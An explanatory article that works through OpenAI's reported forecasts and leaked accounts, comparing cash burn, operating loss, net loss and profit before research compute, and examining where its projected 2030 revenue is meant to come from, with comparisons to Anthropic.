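# OpenAI's forecast that it will make no profit before 2030

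## What was reported in April 2026

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company behind ChatGPT, loses money and forecasts that it will keep losing money until about 2030 while it spends hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power to develop and run its AI models. In the spring of 2026 it was a private company, and outsiders knew about its finances mostly from journalists who had obtained projections it showed to investors, and very little from published accounts.

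One such set of projections appeared in early April 2026, in the Wall Street Journal's *An Inside Look at OpenAI and Anthropic's Finances Ahead of Their IPOs*. Both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, were preparing for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public. The Journal's reporters had seen financial documents from before the funding rounds that the two companies completed early that year. OpenAI expected to spend $121 billion on computing power for AI research in 2028 and to burn $85 billion of cash that year, even after almost doubling its sales. Answering users' requests was costing each company more than half of its revenue. With the cost of research computing included, OpenAI did not expect to break even until the 2030s.

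$121 billion is about nine times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Anthropic expected to spend far less, though computing costs also rose in its most optimistic forecasts.

### How OpenAI earns and spends money

OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions to individuals and companies, and it charges software developers who build its models into their own products. In February 2026 it began testing advertisements. Its 2025 revenue was $13.1 billion, more than three times its 2024 revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. About 5% of ChatGPT's 910 million weekly users, or some 45 million people, pay for it, according to Muppidi (2026) in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Are Missing Their Own Margin Forecasts*. OpenAI hopes to earn money from the rest through advertising, online shopping and cheaper subscriptions.

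Computing dominates the costs. Part of that spending goes to training, which produces a model by having large numbers of chips process text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its answers are good enough. OpenAI pays for training before the model brings in any revenue, and the cost doesn't depend on how many people later use the model. It also pays for experiments, many of which never lead to a product. "Research compute" covers both training runs and experiments.

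Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) describes inference, the running of a finished model, as the computing that lets models answer people's questions. Inference costs money every time somebody asks something, whether or not that person has a subscription. OpenAI spent $8.4 billion on it in 2025, by Muppidi's figures, or 64 cents for every dollar of revenue, which fits the Journal's "more than half".

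OpenAI cannot serve its customers without paying for inference. Research compute it could in principle cut back, so far as its contracts with suppliers allow, and go on selling the models it already has. How much difference this makes can be worked out roughly for 2028. OpenAI expected about $62 billion of revenue in 2027, so "almost doubling" gives something under $124 billion for the year after. Research compute alone would take nearly all of that, and investors or lenders would have to cover most of the inference, the salaries and everything else. Leave research compute out, and the same year looks healthy. Adding $121 billion back to a cash burn of $85 billion turns it into a surplus of about $36 billion. (The sum is only approximate, because the computing that a company uses in a year and the cash that it pays for computing in that year need not match.)

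OpenAI responded to the April figures by saying that it puts growth before profit and could cut training. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had made the same argument in November 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported her as saying that the company had healthy margins and could break even if it wanted to. Sam Altman, the chief executive, argued that month that having too little computing power was a bigger and more likely risk for OpenAI than having too much.

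The reply's arithmetic holds up, but it is less convincing that OpenAI could comfortably make this choice. If OpenAI stopped training models while its rivals continued, its product would soon be out of date. OpenAI could show a surplus in 2028 by giving up research, but its forecast of $120 billion in revenue that year presumably assumes that training continues, so revenue might fall short.

### Cash burn and annualized revenue

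Cash burn, one of the measures in these reports, is the cash a company spends in a period beyond what it takes in. Accountants call this negative free cash flow. It is the best guide to how much money OpenAI has to raise, but it is easy to confuse with a loss. The two differ because some costs involve no cash, and others are paid in one year but counted in another.

In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $5.7 billion and burned $3.7 billion of cash, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, which relays figures from documents that OpenAI gave its shareholders. Its operating loss, the amount by which its running costs exceeded its revenue, was $9.3 billion. Pay in the form of shares, which costs the other shareholders but uses no cash, accounts for more than $2.3 billion of the difference between the loss and the cash burned. On that evidence,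 $85 billion may well be too low a figure for OpenAI's expected loss in 2028.

Annualized revenue is the revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year. Muppidi reported that OpenAI multiplies the last four weeks' revenue by 12, which covers only 48 weeks and so slightly understates a full year at the same pace. When a company is growing fast, its annualized revenue is well above its actual revenue in any year so far. OpenAI finished 2025 with annualized revenue of $21.4 billion, but its revenue for the year was $13.1 billion. By the end of February 2026, the annualized figure had passed $25 billion.

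Because of the same gap, two of OpenAI's figures could both turn out to be right. It forecast $30 billion of revenue for all of 2026, and in September it said it was on track to exceed $40 billion of annualized revenue, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). The article also warns against comparing OpenAI's total with Anthropic's, because the two companies account differently for some sales made through cloud partners. In April, a columnist at The Information, a subscription technology news site, was already tired of seeing growth announced as annualized revenue and wanted proper financial disclosure. The forecasts for 2028 and 2030 use ordinary yearly revenue.

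### The same forecast in February

Much of what the Journal published in April was already public. On 20 February 2026 The Information had reported new OpenAI projections that raised expected revenue over the next five years by about 27% and more than doubled expected cash burn through 2030. The projected cost of running and training AI models over that period was $665 billion. The Decoder passed on the yearly cash figures: a burn of $25 billion in 2026, $57 billion in 2027, $85 billion in 2028 and $51 billion in 2029, followed by a positive cash flow of $39 billion in 2030. The Journal printed the same figure for 2028 six weeks later.

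The research figures are also consistent. The February forecast put training costs at $32 billion in 2026, around $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. With the Journal's figure of $121 billion for 2028, that leaves about $222 billion for 2029 and 2030. Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, wrote in *OpenAI's Magical Thinking* (2026) that training costs would drop by roughly $28 billion in 2030, which implies about $125 billion for 2029 and $97 billion for 2030. Fast Company's *OpenAI doesn't expect to be profitable until at least 2030*, which repeated the Journal's figures, shows the same pattern, with the cost slightly higher in 2029 than in 2028 and then below "$100 million" (plainly a slip for "billion") in 2030.

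The reported figures for 2030 revenue match a little less closely. Fast Company gives roughly $275 billion, *OpenAI's Long Range Forecasts* (Peers, 2026) gives $284 billion, and *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026) gives a figure above $280 billion from a person familiar with the matter. Differences of that size could come from rounding or from two drafts of one forecast. All these reporters very likely saw or were told about the same set of projections.

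Several news organizations reported the same $85 billion figure, which is good evidence that OpenAI made this forecast. Their agreement doesn't make the forecast more likely to be correct, because they all relied on OpenAI's own estimate. The Journal added the research figure for 2028, the comparison with Anthropic, and the fact that both companies had shown investors their profits with and without training costs.

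The date had also been reported earlier. In January, Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI did not expect to turn a profit until 2030, and in November 2025 Fortune reported that OpenAI would become cash flow positive in 2029 or 2030.

### Positive cash flow, break-even and profit

Headlines about the forecast tended to conflate three claims. The Information reported that OpenAI expected its cash flow to turn positive in 2030. The Journal reported that OpenAI expected to break even in the 2030s, including the cost of research compute. Fast Company, drawing on the Journal's report, wrote that OpenAI expected no profit until at least 2030.

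Of these claims, only the one about cash includes a specific year and amount. It could come true even if OpenAI reported a loss that year, because a company that pays its staff partly in shares can take in more cash than it spends while its total costs, including those shares, exceed its revenue. "In the 2030s" is much less specific, since it could mean 2030 or 2034. "Until at least 2030" rules out a profit before 2030 but doesn't mean there will be one that year.

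All three claims can be true together, and the projections support each one roughly as worded. The April reports do not say that OpenAI told investors in early 2026 to expect a profit in 2030. Readers can easily get that impression because the press switches freely between profit and cash flow. The Journal follows its sentence about burning $85 billion with a remark that "such losses" would dwarf those of virtually any other public company in history. In June, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Files for IPO Just Days After Anthropic* used the cash measure again, reporting that OpenAI would not turn cash-flow positive until 2030.

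### A projection made for investors

OpenAI prepared these numbers while it was raising money. In February it was negotiating a funding round of more than $100 billion, and in March it closed one of $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Fast Company noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had made its filings for a public offering official when the Journal's article came out. OpenAI filed a registration statement with the US securities regulator in June, but confidentially, so the public could not check the leaked figures against it.

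A company seeking money has a strong incentive to be optimistic about its revenue and about when its losses will end. It has less incentive to exaggerate the losses, though a large spending plan also helps it argue that it needs the money. So 2030 is best taken as the earliest date for positive cash flow that OpenAI was willing to give people it wanted money from. The $121 billion is a plan, which OpenAI can change.

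Peers was sceptical of the forecast for 2030. Revenue grows by about $100 billion, or 54%, from 2029, and cash flow improves by $90 billion. Training costs fall by just enough to offset the continued rise in inference costs, which Peers found "a little too convenient". Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against companies' shares, said such five-year AI forecasts "are just guesses". In April Peers advised OpenAI to stop issuing long-range revenue forecasts, noting that this one included $102 billion of advertising revenue in 2030 from a business that had started tests two months earlier.

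OpenAI's forecast one year ahead was almost exactly right about revenue but badly wrong about costs. Its 2025 revenue was $100 million above its projection, an error of less than 1%. It had expected to keep 46% of its revenue after the direct cost of delivering its services, but it kept 33%, largely because demand exceeded the computing power it had reserved and it had to buy more at higher prices. Both revenue and costs need to go as planned for cash flow to turn positive in 2030. By September, the press had reported later projections, and the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030* put the cash that OpenAI expected to use between 2026 and 2030 at $278 billion, compared with a total of $179 billion in the yearly figures from February.

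## How large the losses are, by each measure of profit

OpenAI lost $8 billion, $21 billion, $39 billion or $60 billion in 2025, depending on what is counted. The three larger figures come from its audited accounts, and the smallest from an unnamed person familiar with the matter. OpenAI told investors to expect a small profit in 2026 by another measure, which excludes the cost of computing power used for research.

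The accounts leaked in June 2026. The independent journalist Ed Zitron published their main figures for 2024 and 2025 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Financial Times confirmed the totals with people familiar with the matter and published them in *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO*. An auditor has checked these numbers, so they are more reliable than any projection, but the public still hasn't seen the documents. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, reserved judgment on leaked figures. Some caution is fair, but the revenue figure matches the $13.1 billion reported months earlier, and two newsrooms vouch for the rest.

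### From revenue to the operating loss

The operating loss includes running costs such as research and share-based pay, but not interest or changes in the value of financial instruments.

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
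| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.0 |
| **Operating loss** | **8.78** | **20.92** |
| Net loss | 8.84 | 60.35 |
| Part assigned to other owners | 3.74 | 21.82 |
| **Net loss attributed to OpenAI** | **5.09** | **38.53** |

OpenAI spent $2.60 for each dollar of revenue in 2025. More than half of that went to research and development, which cost more than the company's entire revenue in both 2024 and 2025. Sales and marketing spending grew fastest, to five times its 2024 level. The operating loss rose by $12 billion, to 2.4 times its 2024 level, but revenue grew to 3.5 times, so the loss per dollar of revenue fell from $2.37 to $1.60.

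Cost of revenue is the direct cost of delivering the service, mostly inference. It is $7.5 billion, which is less than the $8.4 billion that Muppidi reported for inference alone. Either OpenAI's accountants put some inference under another heading, or the two figures are based on different definitions of inference.

Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, charged the company $17.2 billion in 2025, half of its total costs. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up*, these charges made up about 81% of the cost of revenue and 55% of research and development costs. Microsoft and SoftBank, another large shareholder, also provided about 9% of OpenAI's revenue between them.

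Research and development includes more than research compute, though commentators often treat the two as the same. Microsoft's charges made up $10.59 billion of OpenAI's research and development spending, and Zitron takes them to be mostly the cost of training. The remaining $8.6 billion or so presumably went on researchers' pay (including their shares), data, and computing from other suppliers. AI After Hours' *OpenAI vs Anthropic*, a newsletter article from April, puts OpenAI's spending on training in 2025 at $25 billion. The accounts rule this out, because the audited total for all research and development is lower.

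### From the operating loss to the net loss

The net loss, the final accounting loss including items outside normal operations, was $60.35 billion. It consists of the $20.92 billion operating loss plus a $41.55 billion charge for a rise in the value of certain rights that investors held, less about $2 billion from interest and other smaller items.

The $41.55 billion charge arose from OpenAI's old legal structure. Until it became a public benefit corporation late in 2025, its investors held rights they could later convert into a stake, instead of ordinary shares. According to the Financial Times, American accounting rules treat such rights as a debt, which the company has to revalue as its valuation rises. Each increase in the debt counts as a loss, and OpenAI's loss was so large because its valuation had risen so much. For example, if an investor's rights amount to 1% of a company worth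 $300 billion, the company records a debt of about $3 billion. If new investors then value the company at $500 billion, the debt becomes $5 billion and the company books a $2 billion loss, though it has paid nobody anything.

The newspaper's source put the charge at roughly $30 billion, compared with $41.55 billion in the accounts. Nobody has publicly reconciled the two figures. The gap may exist because the larger figure also covers warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price), or because part of the charge belongs to other owners, but both explanations are guesses.

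The same source said that the charge was not expected to recur, but a very similar one had already occurred in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI made a net loss of more than $21.3 billion that quarter, of which $12.4 billion came from revaluing investor rights, The Decoder reported.

The $38.53 billion loss in the headlines is what remains of the $60.35 billion loss after OpenAI assigned $21.82 billion to "noncontrolling" owners. This is probably ordinary accounting. A company that controls a subsidiary must count all of the subsidiary's revenue and costs as its own, even when outsiders own part of it. It then divides the resulting profit or loss between itself and the outsiders. Zitron found this step unclear and described it as removing costs, but under this treatment the costs remain and the outside owners bear some of them. It is unknown how OpenAI set the outside owners' share, which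 was 42% of the loss in 2024 and 36% in 2025.

The "nearly eightfold" rise in OpenAI's loss, from $5.09 billion to $38.53 billion, mostly reflects a revaluation that used no cash. The operating loss is a much better guide to whether the company can break even, because it covers the full cost of running the business and changes only when revenue or costs change.

### The $8 billion figure

According to the Financial Times' source, OpenAI lost $8 billion excluding the revaluation and other non-cash costs, such as share-based pay and computing credits from Microsoft.

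Some coverage presented the $8 billion as the company's real loss. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) says this figure excludes only the revaluation and "better reflects the company's underlying operations". The subtraction seems to work, because $38.5 billion less about $30 billion is about $8.5 billion. But the revaluation was never part of the $20.92 billion operating loss, so excluding it doesn't reduce that loss. Even the full net loss is $18.8 billion without the revaluation. Getting from the operating loss to $8 billion requires excluding about $13 billion of ordinary running costs as well.

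Prof G Media, which publishes a business newsletter, said the two figures could not be reconciled and concluded that somebody was either confused or lying. A reader replied that the $8 billion was probably a cash measure, and that investment analysts routinely exclude non-cash costs to see how long a company's money will last.

Other evidence supports the reader. In February, The Manila Times' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026) cited a Reuters source who said that OpenAI "spent $8 billion" in 2025, against a target of $9 billion. With $13 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs, the $8 billion can only be cash burn. The target also matches a projection that Fortune reported in November 2025, in which OpenAI expected to spend roughly $22 billion that year on sales of $13 billion. Fortune called the $9 billion difference a net loss. Audited costs were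 $12 billion higher than projected, which is nearly the whole gap between the $8 billion and the operating loss, so the projection very likely left out the same non-cash items.

The $8 billion figure for cash burn in 2025 also looks right as a share of the operating loss. It is 38% of that year's loss, close to the 40% in the first quarter of 2026, when both numbers are known.

Pay in shares may account for roughly half of the $13 billion gap. The source gave no amount for it, but according to The Decoder it topped $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. If it rose steadily in between, the total for 2025 was about $6 billion. That leaves about $7 billion for Microsoft's credits, depreciation of equipment, and bills that OpenAI had received but not yet paid. The source gave no amounts for these either, so this part of the gap remains unexplained.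 OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year, but without the balance at the start of the year, it is impossible to tell how much of that was new.

The $8 billion figure is a reasonable measure of the cash OpenAI used up in 2025, but it understates the company's loss because it leaves out shares given to staff and computing paid for with credits. The shares dilute everyone else's stake, and once the credits run out, OpenAI has to buy the same computing with money.

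### Profit before research compute

The measure in the April forecast excludes a different cost, research compute. According to Digital Today's account of the Wall Street Journal's report, OpenAI was on track for a small pretax operating profit in 2026 by this measure, and Anthropic could make one too in an optimistic scenario.

Profit before research compute is revenue minus all running costs except the computing power used to develop models. The subtracted costs apparently include researchers' salaries, but it is unclear from the reports whether they include pay in shares.

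The audited accounts set limits on what this measure would have been in 2025. Research compute can't exceed the whole of research and development. Without any research and development at all, salaries included, OpenAI would still have had an operating loss of $1.74 billion. If research compute was only the $10.59 billion that Microsoft charged, the loss before research compute was about $10.3 billion. The true figure presumably lies between those two, so a small profit in 2026 required an improvement of somewhere between $2 billion and $10 billion in one year. (If OpenAI also leaves out pay in shares, it had less far to go.)

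AI After Hours scorns the measure in *OpenAI vs Anthropic*, claiming never to have seen a company present earnings without the part of its business that might bankrupt it. It says OpenAI is asking investors to see the company as "two businesses stapled together", value the profitable one that sells answers, and take the research laboratory on trust. It objects that the two can't be separated.

Other companies have left important costs out of their profit measures. Groupon, which sold discount vouchers, filed for its public offering in 2011 with a measure that excluded the cost of recruiting new subscribers. It withdrew the measure after the American securities regulator questioned it. In 2018 WeWork, which rented out shared offices, showed bond investors "community-adjusted EBITDA", a measure of earnings that excluded everyday costs such as marketing and administration. Both companies had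 left out costs they needed to keep paying in order to grow. Research compute is the same kind of cost, and for OpenAI it is far larger relative to revenue than administration is for most companies.

There is still a case for showing profit before research costs, because the total loss doesn't show whether the existing products cover their own costs. A company that loses money on each customer even before research costs will lose more as it grows, while one that makes money on each customer can put it towards research. Both could report a $20 billion loss, but their situations are very different for an investor. The measure misleads mainly when people quote it without the figure that includes research, which OpenAI also gave investors.

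### The first three quarters of 2026

OpenAI's quarterly results use another measure, the adjusted operating loss, which leaves out pay in shares. Dividing it by revenue gives the adjusted operating margin. A margin of -122% means the company lost $1.22 for every dollar it took in.

| $ billion | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 22.4 |
| Adjusted operating loss | 7.0 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 28.0 |
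| Adjusted operating margin | -122% | -150% | -109% | -125% |
| Pay in shares | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 7.1 |
| Operating loss | 9.3 | 12.3 | 13.5 | 35.1 |
| Operating loss as a share of revenue | 163% | 184% | 135% | 157% |

All of these numbers reached the press through leaks or private briefings. The first-quarter margin appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned*, and Zitron, in *OpenAI Had A Negative 122% Non-GAAP Operating Margin In Q1 2026*, used it to calculate a loss of about $6.95 billion. The second-quarter operating loss comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*, and the adjusted losses for the second and third quarters come from Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Both articles relay reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The Chinese financial news site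 金融界, in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), repeats the Journal's figure of $2.6 billion for pay in shares in the third quarter. The $2.2 billion for the second quarter is the difference between that quarter's operating and adjusted losses.

When only the first-quarter margin was known, Zitron objected that nobody had said whether it included training costs, or what else OpenAI had left out besides pay in shares. Later figures largely resolve this. In the first and third quarters, the adjusted loss and pay in shares add up to the full operating loss, within rounding. OpenAI therefore left no other large cost out of the adjusted loss, so it must include research compute.

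Reports on these quarters also confuse losses with cash burn. *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), an analyst note from the data company PitchBook, says OpenAI burned approximately $7 billion in the first quarter, but that was the adjusted loss, and the cash burn was $3.7 billion. PitchBook's own estimate of the quarter's costs puts research and development at 20% of revenue, compared with 147% in the audited accounts for 2025.

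In the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue rose by almost half, and its adjusted loss fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue. But its operating loss over nine months was already two thirds larger than in the whole of 2025. That loss was 157% of revenue, compared with 160% the year before, because costs had grown about as fast as revenue.

Adding each quarter's operating loss to its revenue gives OpenAI's total costs, which were $15.0 billion, $19.0 billion and then $23.5 billion. Costs rose by $4 billion in the second quarter and $4.5 billion in the third, while revenue rose by $1 billion and $3.3 billion. The operating loss can't shrink until revenue grows by more than costs, which didn't happen even in OpenAI's best quarter so far.

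Non-cash items also make up a smaller share of the loss than they did in 2025. OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. If the fourth quarter's operating loss is about the same as the third's, the operating loss for the year will be near $49 billion, and the cash burn will equal about nine tenths of it.

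A company near break-even can report a profit or a loss depending on whether it counts pay in shares and similar items. In the third quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, but its adjusted operating margin was 15%, a profit of about $2.5 billion. OpenAI's third-quarter loss exceeds $10 billion with or without those items.

### Testing the forecast of a small profit

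No published figure gives OpenAI's profit before research compute for 2026, but the quarterly results allow a rough estimate. The February forecast put training costs at $32 billion for the year, or $24 billion by the end of September if spread evenly. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss over the same nine months was $28 billion. If spending on research compute matched the forecast, the business lost about $4 billion before that spending.

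If OpenAI spent $8 billion on research compute in the first quarter, an adjusted loss of $7 billion would mean a profit of about $1 billion before research, which fits the forecast. On the same assumption, it lost $2 billion before research in the second quarter and $3 billion in the third.

This is the version of the test most favourable to OpenAI. OpenAI planned to double its training costs in 2027, so it probably planned to spend more at the end of 2026 than at the beginning. If so, it budgeted less than $24 billion for the first nine months, and the shortfall is larger than $4 billion. Claw Times, a minor site drawing on Digital Today's account of the Journal's documents, puts research compute at roughly $30 billion for the year, which would raise the shortfall to $5.5 billion. If OpenAI counted pay in shares as a cost in its profit forecast, the comparison should start from the full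 operating loss of $35 billion, and the shortfall is about $11 billion.

The cause was higher costs than planned, not weak sales. OpenAI had forecast $30 billion of revenue for 2026, and its revenue by September was $22.4 billion, almost exactly three quarters of that. If the extra costs came from serving users, marketing and staff, OpenAI has very probably not made the small profit it forecast. If they came from research, the forecast may still hold by the measure of profit it uses.

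The second explanation accounts for the whole shortfall only if OpenAI spent $28 billion on research compute in nine months, 17% above plan. If the fourth quarter's adjusted loss matches the third's, OpenAI would need to have spent about $39 billion on research compute over the year, 22% above plan, to break even excluding that spending.

An overrun of that size is believable. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year, about 80% more than it had forecast, and its spending sped up in the second half, according to Dina. It also expects $35 billion of revenue, $5 billion more than planned. Together these figures imply that OpenAI will pay out about $25 billion more cash than it had budgeted. If even a third of the extra was research compute, that would be enough to preserve the small profit. But the cash could equally have gone on equipment, deposits with suppliers or inference, especially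 since OpenAI cut the prices of some of its newest models and so earned less from the same amount of computing.

A pause in training may have lowered OpenAI's research spending. In the summer Altman announced that the company had "paused some frontier RL training" (reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards) until its safeguards caught up with its models' new abilities. The Next Web quotes sceptics who suspected that OpenAI wanted to save money before its public offering. Altman did not say how much computing was involved, and OpenAI's total costs still rose by $4.5 billion in the third quarter.

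Research spending probably ran above plan, though nothing published shows by how much. Each extra dollar of research compute adds a dollar to the operating loss but leaves OpenAI's chosen measure, profit before research compute, unchanged.

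## Where the forecast revenue is to come from

OpenAI recently projected that its revenue in 2030 will be about ten times the 2026 level. It has raised its revenue projections since its February 2026 forecast, most of all for 2027.

| Revenue, $ billion | February 2026 | July 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | about 36 | about 35 |
| 2027 | about 62 | – | about 105 |
| 2030 | 275 to 284 | 350 | – |

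The July figures come from a presentation for a computing deal, as Stan (2026) explains in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Dina relays the December figures.

OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by about 78% a year to rise from $35 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. If it reaches $105 billion in 2027, it would need to grow by about 49% a year after that. This second rate combines the December figure for 2027 with the July target for 2030, so it assumes that OpenAI has kept that target. In the February forecast, revenue still had to grow by about 65% a year after 2027. OpenAI has moved much of the growth forward into 2027, so investors can soon check whether it happens.

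Tripling revenue in 2027 would require faster growth than in 2026, since the $35 billion for 2026 is only 2.7 times the revenue of 2025. Companies usually grow more slowly as they get bigger. Still, Anthropic has recently far more than tripled its revenue. It had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in all of 2025, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, and about $28 billion in the second and third quarters of 2026 alone. So the demand exists, but Anthropic started from a smaller base and competes for many of the customers OpenAI wants.

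The Decoder breaks down the February forecast of 2030 revenue by line of business. Consumer products would bring in about $150 billion, ChatGPT Enterprise and other business products $70 billion, and hardware and other new products $15 billion. The API (application programming interface), which lets developers' software send requests to OpenAI's models, would bring in another $47.5 billion.

Hardware is the most speculative of these lines, but it matters least to the forecast. OpenAI expected $100 million from hardware and other new products in 2026 and $1.5 billion in 2027, and its first device could ship in spring 2027. If the whole line earned nothing, revenue in 2030 would be about 5% below the forecast.

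### Subscriptions and advertising

The four lines add up to $282.5 billion, nearly all of the $284 billion total that Peers gives. The $102 billion of advertising that Peers also found in the forecast therefore can't be a separate line, and is almost certainly part of the $150 billion from consumers. Subscriptions, shopping and anything else that consumers pay for would then bring in about $48 billion.

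Both parts depend on the number of users. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to grow from 910 million weekly users in February 2026 to 2.75 billion by 2030, about a third of the world's population. It had already missed its goal of a billion by the end of 2025. Altman wrote in an internal memo early in 2026 that ChatGPT was growing by 10% a month again, which would take it past 2.75 billion in about a year. Reaching the target would take growth of only about 25% a year until the end of 2030. It is harder to say how many people who don't already use ChatGPT or one of its rivals want a chatbot every week.

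Earning $48 billion a year from subscriptions would take 200 million subscribers paying an average of $20 a month. That is 7% of 2.75 billion users, a modest rise from the 5% who paid early in 2026. At an average of $10 a month, it would take 400 million subscribers, or 15% of users, which would be hard to reach. Cheaper subscriptions may well pull the average price down towards $10.

To reach the $102 billion forecast for 2030, OpenAI's advertising revenue has to more than triple every year. In August 2026 OpenAI said that advertising was bringing in $1 billion on an annualized basis (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Even if the number of users tripled, most of the increase would have to come from earning more per user. At February's user count, $1 billion is about $1.10 per weekly user per year. The 2030 forecast requires $37, about 34 times as much.

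A billion dollars a year is a respectable start, and advertising revenue can grow very fast at first, while a company is still adding countries and types of advertisement. But six months of sales is too short a record to predict whether ChatGPT will earn $5 or $37 from each user. Advertisers pay most when people are about to buy something, and many ChatGPT conversations are about homework, code or personal problems. Altman once called advertising a "last resort", as Landymore recalls.

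OpenAI's forecast depends heavily on advertising. Even if advertising revenue grew thirtyfold, to $30 billion in 2030, it would fall $72 billion short of the forecast. That shortfall is more than OpenAI expected to earn that year from ChatGPT Enterprise and its other business products combined.

### Business customers

In February, OpenAI expected annual revenue from its business products to grow from $2 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2030, which means doubling every year. Together with the API, these products would bring in $117.5 billion, or 42% of the total, still less than consumers would.

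By November 2026, businesses had apparently come to account for most of OpenAI's sales, according to its president, Greg Brockman (as reported by Landymore). He was presumably counting developers who use the API, since the other business products had been so small a year earlier.

Growth figures that OpenAI gave investors make the claim believable. Annualized revenue grew by 77% in the third quarter, and annualized revenue from businesses grew by 107%, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). If businesses accounted for 43% of revenue at the end of June, those rates would have raised their share to half by the end of September.

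Business sales would have to grow by about 50% a year to reach $117.5 billion in 2030, starting from about $25 billion, half of OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of September. That is demanding but far easier than what OpenAI needs from advertising. The July revenue target for 2030 is about $68 billion higher than February's. If business sales supplied all of the increase, they would make up 53% of revenue and have to grow by about 70% a year.

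Anthropic's customers offer some evidence of how far business spending on AI can rise. 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书* summarizes an October discussion of Anthropic's prospectus among analysts at SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm. Customers were spending about $9 for every $1 they had spent with Anthropic a year earlier. Even so, Anthropic accounted for less than 0.1% of the average costs of its Fortune 500 customers. On those numbers, a big company could multiply its AI spending several times before it became one of the company's main expenses.

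The same discussion raises the risk that customers who move quickly to new models may also leave OpenAI for another supplier. About 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released since April. One side argued that OpenAI would have to accept a smaller market share and lower margins because it no longer makes the strongest model, and might have to compete on price for years. The other side pointed to OpenAI's sales force, its long contracts and many companies' habit of using several models at once.

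OpenAI's recovery in the third quarter fits both views. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes it to newer models and business products. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) also cites "aggressive price cuts" and AI agents, systems that do work for customers with little supervision.

Price cuts make any revenue target harder to reach, because use has to grow faster than revenue. If OpenAI cuts its average price by 30% and revenue still rises by half, its customers are using 2.1 times as much (1.5 divided by 0.7). For revenue to grow tenfold over four years while prices halve every year, use has to grow 160-fold. That could happen, since agents use far more computing than a person typing questions, and lower prices can make new uses worthwhile. But revenue gained through price cuts helps OpenAI towards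 break-even only if the cost of each answer also falls.

Investors expect Anthropic to grow to a similar size. PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion made sense only if the company had between $345 billion and $450 billion of revenue in 2030. Together with OpenAI's $350 billion, that would mean customers paying the two companies about $700 billion to $800 billion a year. Both could succeed if the market becomes that large. Otherwise, OpenAI would have to take customers from Anthropic, which had 70% more revenue in the third quarter.

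### How the two companies count a sale through a partner

That comparison with Anthropic is a little unfair to OpenAI. Both companies sell some of their AI through cloud providers such as Amazon, which rent out computing and software over the internet, but record those sales differently. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) illustrates the difference with a customer who pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and treats the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales.

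Accountants call these methods gross and net booking. American accounting rules permit each depending on the company's role in the sale, especially who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic regards itself as the seller and the cloud provider as a sales channel.

The table's $16 for the provider's cut is about what Anthropic pays on such a sale, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters report. The $40 for running the model is an assumption.

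| A $100 sale through a cloud provider | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Cost of running the model | $40 | $40 |
| Provider's cut, as a sales expense | $16 | – |
| **Profit on the sale** | **$44** | **$44** |
| Gross margin | 60% | 52% |

The profit in dollars is the same under either method, so the choice can't bring break-even closer. Gross booking makes revenue look 19% higher on such a sale. It also raises the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the service. Anthropic puts the provider's cut under sales and marketing, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and gross margin excludes those costs.

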